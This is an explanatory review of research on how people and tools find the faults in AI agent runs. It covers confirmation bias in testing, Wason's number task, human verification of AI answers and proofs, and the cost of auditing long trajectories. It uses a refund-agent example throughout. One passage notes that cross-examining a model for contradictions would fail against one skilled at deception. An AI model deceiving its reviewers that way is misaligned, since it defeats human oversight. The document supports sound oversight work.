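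Developers can also miss a cause when several act together. Suppose the agent saves an incomplete list of exchange rates at step 10, then treats every missing rate as zero at step 41. Neither mistake alone would make the total wrong. A developer who checks only the running total will trace the error to step 41 and may never look at the list.

Often the developer has no way to check the middle of a run. Counting rows is easy, but judging whether a half-finished plan is right is hard. The developer could correct the plan, let the agent continue and see whether it still fails, but because agents vary from run to run, each check would take several attempts. Even occasional misjudgements add up. If each of the six checks has an independent 90% chance of being right, all six will be right only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time.

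### Giving people a list of suspects

Tools can also rank the places to look. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested one that compares passing and failing runs, then lists the lines of code most strongly associated with failure. The participants were 34 graduate students, some with industry experience. One task was to find why square blocks in a Tetris game rose when the player tried to rotate them. The other was to find a harder bug in a library that reads XML.

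Among the first 24 students, those with the list took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds on the Tetris bug, and those without it took 14 minutes 14 seconds. Neither this difference nor the one on the harder bug was statistically significant. The list did help the ten students who solved both tasks on Tetris, where they took 8 minutes 51 seconds with it and 14 minutes 28 seconds without it, but the researchers formed this group after seeing the results.

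They then gave the other ten students different versions of the list. For half the experiment, they moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th place to 35th and the faulty XML line from 83rd to 16th. Neither change made a significant difference, although an experiment with ten people could detect only a large one.

The students' clicks help explain why rank mattered so little. The students jumped around the list, looking for lines that fitted their own ideas about the bug. Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line, but only one stopped using the tool at that point. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. They had seen the fault without recognising it. Many students said they wanted more context, such as the values the program was using at the time.

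The list did have one apparent benefit. Several students without it stopped the square from rising by changing the rotation code, but left the actual fault in place. Nobody who used the list to find the fault did this.

The experiment tested only students on two bugs, so it is weak evidence of how much time a particular tool would save. Its finding that people need an explanation as well as a location is more likely to apply to agents. If a tool marked step 4 of the refund run as suspicious, a reader would still see a filter and a reason for it that both looked sensible. They would need the row counts from before and after the filter to understand what went wrong.

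### How far do professionals agree?

In a study by Böhme and colleagues, an average of about ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of each bug. For most bugs, more than three-quarters independently named the same location in the code as the most important. Those who disagreed with the majority rated their confidence at 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the rest.

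They were much less successful at fixing the bugs. Of 290 fixes, 97% passed the test that had originally failed, but the researchers judged only 63% correct after reviewing the code. More than half of the 108 incorrect fixes broke something that had worked before. Another 22 repaired only part of the problem, and 19 removed the symptom without addressing the cause. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one participant wrote a correct fix that took a different approach from the original developer's.

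The agreement on causes is impressive, but the study's conditions made agreement easier. Every participant had a test that failed reliably and a report with the expected result. Only twelve of the 89 invited engineers finished, and they may have been unusually capable or persistent. People investigating an agent often have neither a reliable test nor an expected result, so they will probably agree less.

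The gap between passing a test and fixing a fault is probably at least as wide for agents. Suppose a developer tells the refund agent never to leave out a currency, then tests whether it adds up all 1,240 rows. The agent passes, but it still has no exchange rate. If the euro refunds came to €9,000, worth $9,900, it might add 9,000 to 84,300 and report $93,300. The correct total is $94,200, so the new error is smaller than the old one and harder to notice.

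## How does confirmation bias affect testing and judging?

After telling the refund agent never to leave out a currency, the developer checked whether it added up all 1,240 rows. Confirmation bias could have led the developer to choose this check, which the agent was likely to pass, and to treat the pass as proof that the fix had worked.

Confirmation bias can affect how a person chooses tests, how they weigh the results, or both. A tester might pick demanding tests but explain away the failures, or pick easy tests but read the results fairly. Experiments on software testers mostly study how they choose tests, while experiments on people who receive AI advice mostly study how they weigh that advice.

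### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Much of the research on how people choose tests goes back to an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenter shows the participant the numbers 2-4-6 and says that they fit a hidden rule.
2. The participant proposes three more numbers and writes down the reason for choosing them.
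3. The experimenter says whether those numbers fit the rule.
4. The participant keeps proposing numbers until they feel ready to announce the rule. If they get it wrong, they can carry on for up to 45 minutes in total.

The hidden rule is "any three numbers in increasing order". Suppose a participant guesses that the numbers must go up by two. They try 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, hear "yes" each time, and announce the wrong rule. All three sets fit both the guess and the hidden rule, so a "yes" could not show which was correct. Hearing "yes" to 1-2-3, which does not go up by two, would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

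Of Wason's 29 participants, six announced the right rule at their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. Wason calculated the ratio of tests using numbers that did not fit a person's current guess to tests using numbers that did. The ratio averaged 1.79 for those who were right first time and 0.24 for everyone else, or roughly one test that did not fit the guess for every four that did. The size of this gap is uncertain because only six people were right first time.

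### When positive tests work

In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that Wason's participants had used a sensible strategy on a task where it happened to work badly. Positive tests try cases that should fit the current guess, and negative tests try cases that should not. Whether either can expose a mistaken guess depends on how the guess differs from the truth:

| The guess | Can a positive test show that it is wrong? | Can a negative test? |
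|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | No | Yes |
| Too broad | Yes | No |
| Too narrow in some ways and too broad in others | Yes | Yes |

Wason's task belongs in the top row, because the guess "goes up by two" is narrower than the rule "increases". The same can happen in debugging. Suppose the shop starts selling in pounds too, and the agent leaves out every refund that isn't in dollars. A developer who thinks it leaves out only those in euros can test any number of quarters with euro refunds and see the expected error every time. They would have to test a quarter with refunds in pounds and none in euros, where they expect no error, to discover that the guess is too narrow. Otherwise they might write an instruction about euros and leave the problem with pounds unfixed.

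When positive and negative tests could both expose a mistake in the tester's guess about where the agent fails, positive tests are often quicker. Let *H* be the cases where the tester expects a failure and *T* the cases where the agent fails. A positive test, which tries a case in *H*, contradicts the guess with probability P(not *T* | *H*). A negative test, which tries a case outside *H*, does so with probability P(*T* | not *H*).

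For example, a tester thinks the agent fails on the 100 of 1,000 possible requests that involve partial refunds. It does fail on 100 requests, but only 50 of them involve partial refunds. If the tester runs a positive test by picking a random partial-refund request, there is a 50% chance that the agent will unexpectedly succeed. If they pick one of the other 900 at random, there is only a 5.6% chance (50/900) that it will unexpectedly fail. The positive test is nine times as likely to reveal the tester's mistake. When the sets of suspected and actual failures are the same size, positive tests are more likely to reveal a mistake as long as each set covers less than half of all possible requests.

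The advantage of positive tests depends on how the tester words the belief. Someone who thinks "the agent is right except on partial refunds" holds the same view, but their positive tests are the other 900 requests, so negative tests would serve them better. With either wording, the efficient choice is to test where failures seem likely.

### Do software testers prefer positive tests?

Software testers usually work from the hypothesis that the program does what its specification says, so their positive tests tend to be slow to find flaws. Testers still choose them far more often than negative tests. Barbee Teasley and colleagues studied testers in the laboratory and at work in the early 1990s. *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality* (Calikli and Bener, 2013) reports that Teasley's team found testers were four times as likely to choose positive tests as negative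 ones.

Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. They found that testers preferred positive tests in every condition. Greater expertise and more complete specifications partly reduced this bias, while errors in the program sometimes increased it. In a second study, they asked testers to think aloud and found that the specification shaped the testers' hypotheses.

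Expertise may protect against confirmation bias less than this suggests. The advanced testers in these experiments were senior and graduate students in computer science. *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers* (Calikli and Bener, 2015) cites Teasley's group as having found that experienced programmers and testers were as prone to the bias as novices.

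The preference for positive tests also appears in industry. In 2013, Causevic and colleagues published an experiment there on test-driven development, where programmers write tests before the code. Participants wrote significantly more positive tests than negative ones, although the negative tests were more likely to detect defects.

A ratio of four to one is hard to interpret without knowing what tests were available. If a program has 80 worthwhile positive tests and 20 worthwhile negative ones, a tester who picks at random will also choose, on average, four positive tests for every negative one.

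### What counts as a biased test?

Researchers classify tests in different ways. Suppose a specification says that a form's phone number field must reject letters, and a tester types letters into it. Leventhal and colleagues would count this as a negative test because letters are invalid input. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, would count it as consistent with the specification because it checks a behavior the specification describes. They would count a test of whether the field accepts a plus sign as inconsistent because the specification doesn't mention plus signs.

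Salman and colleagues carried out a family of four experiments, beginning with one in Oulu, Finland. For the Oulu experiment, the researchers listed 18 possible tests that followed the specification and 50 that went beyond it. They scored each participant with this formula:

*z* = *c*/18 − *i*/50

Here *c* is the number of consistent tests the person wrote and *i* is the number of inconsistent ones. A score above zero indicates confirmation bias. Someone who writes nine tests of each kind scores 9/18 − 9/50 = 0.32, so they still count as biased. With nine consistent tests, they would need 25 inconsistent ones to reach zero. The formula treats covering half of the unusual cases as equivalent to covering half of the specified ones. Many teams would not consider these equivalent, because they need to know that the promised functions work before they try anything unusual.

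A test that follows the specification isn't necessarily a biased choice. The program may fail it, and if the specification fully describes what the program should and shouldn't do, such tests can cover everything. Calikli and Bener recommend starting with these positive tests and then switching to negative ones. Asking the refund agent for last quarter's total is an ordinary test, yet the agent gives the wrong figure. The tester shows bias by stopping after tests like this one, or by choosing them because they expect the agent to pass.

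An agent's specification is often only a sentence or two, so it doesn't cover most of what can go wrong. Leventhal and colleagues found that people preferred positive tests more strongly when specifications were less complete. People who test agents may therefore be especially prone to this preference. This inference is moderately strong because the way people use specifications probably hasn't changed much since 1994, but nobody in those experiments tested anything like an agent.

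### Do biased developers produce more defects?

In *Preliminary analysis of the effects of confirmation bias on software defect density*, Calikli and Bener (2010) looked for a link between developers' confirmation bias and the quality of finished software. They gave developers Wason's number task and a set of logic puzzles, then compared the scores with defect records. The study identified 124 groups at a telecommunications company, each made up of developers who had worked on the same files. A model based on the test scores accounted for about 42% of the variation in the share of files with defects, but they expected it to account for only about 32% in new data.

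Their 2013 study used five datasets from two companies. The ratio from Wason's task, which comes closest to measuring a preference for positive tests, had a correlation of −0.25 with the defect rate. Groups whose members more often tried to disprove their own guesses had slightly fewer defects. The share of abstract logic puzzles that developers answered with no insight into the problem had a much stronger correlation, 0.54. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratio alone accounts for about 6% of the variation in defect rate, and the puzzle measure alone for about 29%.

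Poor reasoning may therefore matter more than a preference for agreeable evidence. Calikli and Bener's definition of confirmation bias covers both, since it includes being unable to apply a strategy for making code fail. In *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010) gave similar tests to 88 people and found that those with better reasoning skills were less biased, whatever their experience or company size. The 2015 study, with 174 participants, also found this link. But people who reason well will naturally do better on a score that partly measures reasoning skill, which complicates Calikli and Bener's advice on who is least biased.

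None of this shows that bias caused the defects. For example, a company might give its hardest code to particular developers, or some groups might work under worse conditions. The researchers also scored each group by its most biased member, on the theory that the weakest member determines a group's performance.

Confirmation bias can also affect debugging. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier studies, reports that it sometimes leads programmers to misidentify why a program failed. For instance, a developer who suspects the refund agent's dates might keep checking them and overlook the filter.

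### Does time pressure increase the bias?

The Oulu experiment tested whether people write more confirming tests when they are short of time. The participants were first-year master's students, and more than 80% had less than six months of testing experience. They designed but did not run tests for MusicFone, a program that recommends artists and finds their concerts. In a pilot run, people had needed 45 minutes on average. In the experiment, one group had 30 minutes and heard three reminders of the time left, while the other had 60 minutes.

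The analysis covered 42 students, 21 in each group. Those given 30 minutes rated the time pressure at a median of 83 out of 100, compared with 55 for those given 60 minutes, but they were no more biased. All 42 students had a *z* score above zero, and the average was slightly higher in the 60-minute group. That group wrote 197 valid tests and the other wrote 174. Nearly all of the difference was in tests that followed the specification, so extra time alone did not lead students to consider unusual cases more often.

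Salman and colleagues then added three replications, analysed all four experiments together, and found that time pressure significantly increased the bias. Results varied between sites for reasons the researchers could not identify. The combined finding deserves more weight than the Oulu result, because an experiment with 42 people can easily miss a modest effect. A manager still can't use it to predict how much a particular team would change under pressure.

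In interviews for *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* (Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), twelve testers also linked time pressure to confirming tests and experience to disconfirming ones. These are the testers' own explanations, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments.

Hurrying has drawbacks and benefits apart from bias. The review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment in which manual testers under time pressure were less effective overall but achieved more for the time they spent. A team could have testers take a quick first look at an agent, then give them more time and explicitly ask for cases outside the specification.

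### Checking an answer that an AI has already given

Someone reviewing an agent's work usually sees its answer before forming an opinion. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people judge AI answers in this situation. In two experiments, participants chose between two answers to questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its answer was right on three-quarters of the questions.

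| | Conversation experiment | Online research experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 192 | 106 |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| How they checked the answer | By questioning the AI, for about 7 minutes | By searching the web, for about 20 minutes |
| Extra help for half of them | AI-written arguments for both answers | AI-written list of points to research |
| Accuracy with extra help | 73% | 73% |
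| Accuracy without it | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 75% | 75% |

In the conversation experiment, people were right 55% of the time before they consulted the AI and 71% afterwards. They would have been right more often if they had copied its answer every time. But in both experiments, people moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not simply obeying it.

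Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the AI to contradict itself, combined information from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work well against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

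In the online research experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong. This still happened in the later part of the study, when they could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

A reviewer could easily do this with the refund agent's justification for its total. If they check the dates and the comparison with the previous quarter, they will find that both are correct. They may then trust the $84,300 more, although neither check could reveal the missing euros.

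The rise in confidence could have causes other than bias. The questions were hard, and a fair-minded person could have found misleading information online. Ten people who searched without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, about the same as the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether hiding the AI's answer would help.

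### Do arguments for both answers help?

Psychologists have long suggested considering the opposite as a remedy for confirmation bias. In the conversation experiment, half the participants read an argument for each answer before they questioned the AI. On average, the odds they gave the AI's original answer rose by a factor of about 2.9, compared with about 5.0 for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the AI was wrong.

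Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and the advantage when the AI was wrong appeared in an unplanned analysis. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. Recchia and colleagues point out that trusting the AI was usually a good strategy in this experiment, since it was right three times out of four.

The balance may be different for someone testing an agent. If missing a failure is much worse than investigating a correct answer, it makes sense to read a case against the agent, even if doing so creates some unnecessary doubt. In the refund run, the tester would ask for the best argument that $84,300 is wrong before checking the agent's reasons.

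The list of research points in the other experiment did not help. Experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first part of the study, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it. AI-generated checks can take up a reviewer's time without directing them to the mistake.

### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

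Recchia and colleagues propose that people got good results by answering when they already knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This explanation is simpler than careful questioning, which might have led to more correct answers in longer conversations. Using this strategy, a person and a model with different gaps in their knowledge can do better together than either alone, even if the person cannot spot a flawed argument. As models learn more, people will have fewer facts to contribute that the models lack.

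The message counts don't prove this explanation, because harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in a reading comprehension task. But the explanation fits the refund example, where a manager could catch the error just by knowing that the shop sells in euros. It suggests choosing reviewers who know things the agent does not, rather than relying on general skill at cross-examination.

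### When the AI repeats a person's mistake

Reviewers who have already formed an opinion may too readily accept an AI's answer that matches it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the images again, this time with an estimate from an AI. They followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their earlier mistake, and agreement with the AI also made them more confident.

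Some of this closeness between the experts' estimates and the AI's would occur without bias, since an expert who gives the same estimate twice will end up near an AI that agrees with it. But the experts also weighted advice differently depending on whether it matched their view, which is harder to explain this way.

The experts made half of their judgements in each round against a timer. Rosbach and colleagues expected this to strengthen confirmation bias, partly because an earlier study had found that criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure. Instead, the experts relied more on the AI in general, and whether it agreed with their earlier estimate mattered less. Time pressure may therefore affect judging advice differently from designing tests, because a person judging advice in a hurry can save effort by accepting the AI's opinion, whatever their own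 was.

Both results are relevant to reviewing agents. A developer who shares the agent's mistaken view that different currencies don't belong in one sum may read its explanation as independent support for that view. Researchers who use interpretability tools run a similar risk when an explanation matches what they expected.

### Do language models test their own guesses any better?

Teams increasingly use language models to test other AI systems, but those models can show confirmation bias too. Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's task to eleven language models, counting three twice because they ran both with and without a mode that writes out reasoning first. Each game began with three numbers that fitted several plausible rules. The model then had 45 turns to test more numbers and guess the hidden rule.

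All eleven models preferred to test numbers that fitted their current guess about the rule. For every 100 such tests, they made between 14 and 72 tests with numbers that did not fit. Models that tried to disprove their guesses more often also tended to find more rules.

The researchers then gave the models two instructions that psychologists had designed for people. The first was to take a property of the last three numbers and try numbers with the opposite property. The second was to find two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. With these instructions, the six models that wrote out their reasoning found an average of 56% of the rules, up from 42%.

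The five models without written reasoning benefited less. The instruction to try opposites raised their average from about 19% to 25%, but the instruction to find two rules lowered it to about 13%. A model apparently needs some ability to plan its tests for the more complicated instruction to help.

Tests that break a guess have an advantage in this task because the hidden rules were generally broad. By Klayman and Ha's argument, positive tests would be more informative on narrow rules. The models' testing preferences also don't fully explain their performance. Qwen3-32B found 41% of the rules when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 33% when it didn't, even though it tried far fewer numbers that broke its guesses. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

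Still, an automated tester may not look for evidence against its own ideas unless it is told to. Teams can ask it to try opposite cases, which takes little effort. If the last test of the refund agent used a quarter with only dollar refunds, the opposite would be a quarter with only euro refunds. An agent that filters for dollars would then report a total of zero, which is obviously wrong.

Salman and colleagues suggest using automated tests for what the specification covers and having people concentrate on what it leaves out. Their interview study also supports asking team members to review each other's tests, and dividing the tests among them so that the tests reflect more than one person's expectations. A language model can do some of this reviewing, but one from the same family as the agent may share the assumption that caused the agent's failure.

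## Can people see where an agent's reasoning went wrong?

Someone reading step 4 of the refund run can ask whether the argument about currencies is sound and whether it made the agent leave out the euros. Knowing about refunds will help them answer the first question, but the second is about the model, and the text may not reveal the answer. In experiments, people have been fairly good at spotting mistakes in short texts but very poor at working out which sentences a model depended on. In a long run, a reader also has to find the right step among dozens.

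### Guessing what the model depended on

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, each solved 15 school maths problems, which produced 30 reasoning texts. The researchers established the true dependence between sentences by experiment:

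1. They picked a target sentence and an earlier sentence that might have influenced it.
2. They deleted the earlier sentence and kept everything else that came before the target.
3. They had the model write the next sentence again, with random variation switched off so that only the deletion could change the result.
4. They had another language model rate how close the new sentence was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or below meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or above meant that it did not. They discarded cases in between.

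The researchers checked 200 of the sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings. They then gave 80 people 50 questions each, for a total of 4,000 responses. Each question showed a reasoning text up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the one sentence of the four that the target depended on. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun without that sentence.

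Participants were right 29% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%. The best person scored 48% and the worst 12%.

One problem was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence gave the length of each sprint. One of the four options restated the problem, including the 60 metres, and another said only that the model would break the problem down step by step. The target depended on the step-by-step remark. Deleting the restatement made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the number in the question.

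The example also shows a limit of the test, which counts any large change in the next sentence as dependence, even if the model would have reached the same answer another way. And if two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, although the model needs one of them. A reader could therefore follow the maths perfectly and still pick the wrong option. The low scores show that understanding the argument barely helped people predict what the model would write, not that they misunderstood it.

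Agreement between readers was a weak sign that they were right. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time. A team that agrees about an agent's reasoning may therefore just share the same intuition. Participants were right 38% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 figure is worse than guessing, so readers' intuitions about that model tended to be wrong.

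### Would experts do better?

Levy and colleagues recruited their participants online. All had a degree, but nobody had to have experience with AI agents. Within this group, background made no significant difference:

| Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Science or technology background, against other backgrounds | 28% against 30% |
| Master's degree, against bachelor's degree | 29% against 28% |
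| Familiar with reasoning texts, against unfamiliar | 29% against 30% |

More frequent users of AI tools did no better either. Participants could earn bonuses for high scores and spent a median of 44 seconds on each question, but those who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right.

This is only weak evidence about experts, because having a science degree is not much like having read agent logs every day for a year. But reading logs may not teach this skill, since readers rarely get feedback on it. A developer eventually learns that the refund total was wrong, but hardly ever learns whether a particular sentence in step 4 made any difference.

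An expert's advantage may be knowing to run a test instead of guessing. A developer could delete the sentence about currencies, let the refund agent continue and see whether it still asks for dollars only. If it repeatedly does, it didn't need that sentence to apply the filter. For this test, the developer must be able to edit the model's reasoning text, which many commercial models don't allow. Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations with different tools.

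### Finding an unsound step in a short text

People do much better when they only have to find a mistake. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used problems from the same collection of school maths. Its 125 participants each read ten worked solutions of four to seven steps. They decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, pointed to the wrong step.

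Participants who read the solutions as plain text detected 73.5% of the errors. Others saw each solution as a diagram that linked each quantity to the ones used to calculate it. They detected 85.6% of the errors and were slightly faster.

The conditions made the readers' task easier. Of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection, 450 contained an error, so a reader who suspected one was usually right. The errors were also planted, such as a wrong unit or a missing step, and a reader could find them by comparing the solution with the problem. By contrast, nothing in the finance manager's request contradicts the refund agent's filter, so a reader would also need to know the business to find the flaw.

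### Mathematicians checking AI proofs

Grading AI-written proofs is much like reviewing an agent's reasoning. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training in mathematics spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs in their own fields and marking where the errors were. Two people graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

Such disagreements are common. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts independently graded solutions to 18 research-level questions. They agreed at least 80% of the time on nine of the questions, between 60% and 79% on eight, and below 60% on one. They mostly agreed on whether a solution succeeded, but agreed less on exactly what was wrong with a failed one. Some graders marked a solution wrong because they did not know that a result it cited existed and applied.

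AI graders make different mistakes from people. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that an automatic grader's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human experts across 170 models. The grader sometimes seemed to catch details that people had overlooked, but it also missed some high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct solutions. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong and confirmed errors in 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a human one that covered more than the statement required, and had faulted it for leaving out the extra case.

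People and AI graders can complement each other. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) began to receive AI-written summaries of possible problems after they had graded several hundred proofs. They said the summaries made them faster and better at detecting errors, though the improvement in accuracy is their own impression. The researchers found that the judges' verdicts matched the AI's about as often as before, which suggests that the summaries did not unduly influence them.

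These results probably overstate how well experts would agree about an agent's reasoning. Mathematicians share a strict standard for proofs, but there is no equally strict standard for a refund report. Graders can also judge a proof from its text alone, whereas someone investigating an agent often needs to know how it arrived at what it wrote.

### What it costs to read a whole run

Agent runs are much longer than these texts. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, collected 1,243 failed runs of agents that answer questions by searching the web. The runs averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. That is around 50,000 English words, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three-quarters of the text came from web pages and search results, and less than a quarter was the agent's reasoning.

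*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it took to check every part of a deep research agent's run. Two annotators, both with master's degrees in computer science and experience of fact-checking, independently examined 20 trajectories. Each trajectory contained about 155 actions and 286 claims, for a total of about 8,800 items across the 20. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, checking them all took each annotator 25 to 50 hours, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per trajectory.

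Before they discussed their differences, the annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items the two annotators agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. Suppose each annotator marks 90% of items as sound and 10% as faulty. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. If they actually agree on 97%, kappa is (0.97 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

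By the usual standards, 0.83 is high, but many of the annotators' questions were narrow, such as whether software had copied the agent's steps correctly from a web page or whether an action fitted the user's request. Deciding which of several mistakes ruined a run takes more judgement, so people will probably agree on it less. Liang and colleagues asked annotators to decide this, but only one person labelled each run, so we can't tell from their labels how often a second person would have chosen a different step.

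AI assistance can reduce the time experts spend looking for errors. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models flag possible errors in 2,790 trajectories, which experts then checked against the record. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on this, an average of at least 45 minutes of expert time per trajectory. However, reviewers may defer to the AI's suggestions, as people often do with AI answers.

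In the same study, agents spent many of their steps searching, but those steps were relatively unlikely to contain an error. The error rate was much higher in steps where the agent made a decision or wrote its final answer. A reader who is short of time could therefore start with the steps where the agent commits to something, such as a candidate answer or, in the refund run, a rule about currencies.

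### The visible error and its cause

Suppose the finance manager also asks the refund agent what share of sales customers got refunded. The run continues:

7. The agent looks up total sales for the quarter in all currencies and gets $1,000,000.
8. It divides $84,300 by $1,000,000 and reports a refund rate of 8.4%.

The manager knows that the rate is normally above 9% and asks a developer to investigate. The developer works backward from step 8, where the error became visible. The division in step 8 is correct, and so is the sales figure in step 7. The refund total comes from step 5, where the agent added up 1,130 amounts correctly. At step 4, the developer finds that 110 refunds in euros are missing. With them included, the rate would have been 9.4%.

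A developer who looked only at step 8 might blame the sales figure, since it includes euros and the refund total doesn't. The agent could make the two consistent by counting only dollar sales. The refund rate might then look normal, but the refund total would still be wrong.

Liang and colleagues define the critical step as the earliest decision that establishes the failure, so that correcting it would make the right answer possible again. Step 5 of the refund run is not critical, because adding up the same rows more carefully would not restore the euros. Neither is step 3, since the agent still had every refund at that point. The critical step is therefore step 4, provided that the agent could have found an exchange rate. If its scaffold gave it no way to find one, correcting step 4 would not be enough, and the developer would have to look beyond the trajectory. The researchers excluded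 failures whose critical step they could not identify from the record, so real investigations will include harder cases than theirs.

After the critical step, the agents in the collection made another 16.7 tool calls on average. In a quarter of the failed runs, the agent retrieved text that contained the correct answer word for word, but rejected or ignored it. A reader who sees only the wrong final answer might assume that the agent had searched badly.

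Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which an agent accepts an unsupported claim and treats it as established in later steps. They also found errors in 36.9% of runs that ended with the right answer, so the first mistake a reader finds may be harmless. To show that it matters, the reader has to trace how the agent used it in later steps.

This is difficult for AI auditors too. The best system that Liang and colleagues tested picked the same critical step as the human annotator in 45% of runs, and a step within the range the annotator considered acceptable in 59%. They also had a model search for the step by repeatedly halving the run, as in debugging. With all three models they tested, this found the exact step less than one percentage point more often than reading the whole run at once. In an open-ended search, it is often unclear whether the work is still sound at the midpoint.

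A diagnosis is more convincing if acting on it fixes the run. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by one agent, returned to the step their auditor had identified as the point where the run went wrong, and gave the agent specific advice on what to do differently. This corrected 17.4% of the runs, compared with 9.4% for restarting from scratch and 5.6% for returning to the same step with only a general instruction to reconsider. Identifying the step was therefore of little use to the agent without advice on what to change.

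### Do debugging tools help?

*AgentStepper* compared two ways of reading trajectories from agents that write and repair software. Six participants read ordinary log files, and six used a debugger that displays the run as a conversation, summarises each event in a sentence and shows how the code changed after every tool call. All twelve answered 14 questions about one agent's run, then looked for bugs in the programs surrounding two other agents. The researchers left one debugger user out of the bug results because that person already knew both agents.

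| Task | Time allowed | With log files | With the debugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a run | 25 minutes | 64% | 67% |
| Finding the bug in a code-repair agent | 12 minutes | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |
| Finding the bug in an agent that sets up and tests software | 12 minutes | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |

In total, people with log files found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts, and people with the debugger found it in 6 of 10. Comprehension scores differed by only three percentage points.

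This is probably because the two kinds of task required different information. The comprehension questions covered facts such as which packages the agent had installed, which a patient reader could find in the log. In the code-repair task, the log was misleading because the agent received a message that its edit to a file had succeeded when a bug had prevented it. The debugger showed the actual code, so users could see that nothing had changed.

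The advice to trust tool calls more than reasoning text needs qualifying, because a trajectory records a tool's output, which does not always match what the tool did. For the refund agent, an equivalent display would show the number of rows after each step.

The experiment is too small to show how much the debugger helps. *AgentStepper* reports a statistically significant difference on both bug tasks, but even if the tool made no difference, at least three of the four people who solved a task would have been debugger users by chance about 20% of the time. Getting the same result on both tasks makes chance a less likely explanation, but the results are not independent because the same people did both. The participants also had not built the agents. Developers would know their own agent better, so they might gain less from the summaries but just as much from seeing the state of the code.

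For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Fourney and colleagues interviewed five people at Microsoft who had built systems in which several agents work together. These developers typically saved all the agents' messages to one text file and read it afterwards. They found it hard to locate errors this way and wanted to be able to interrupt the agents and step in.

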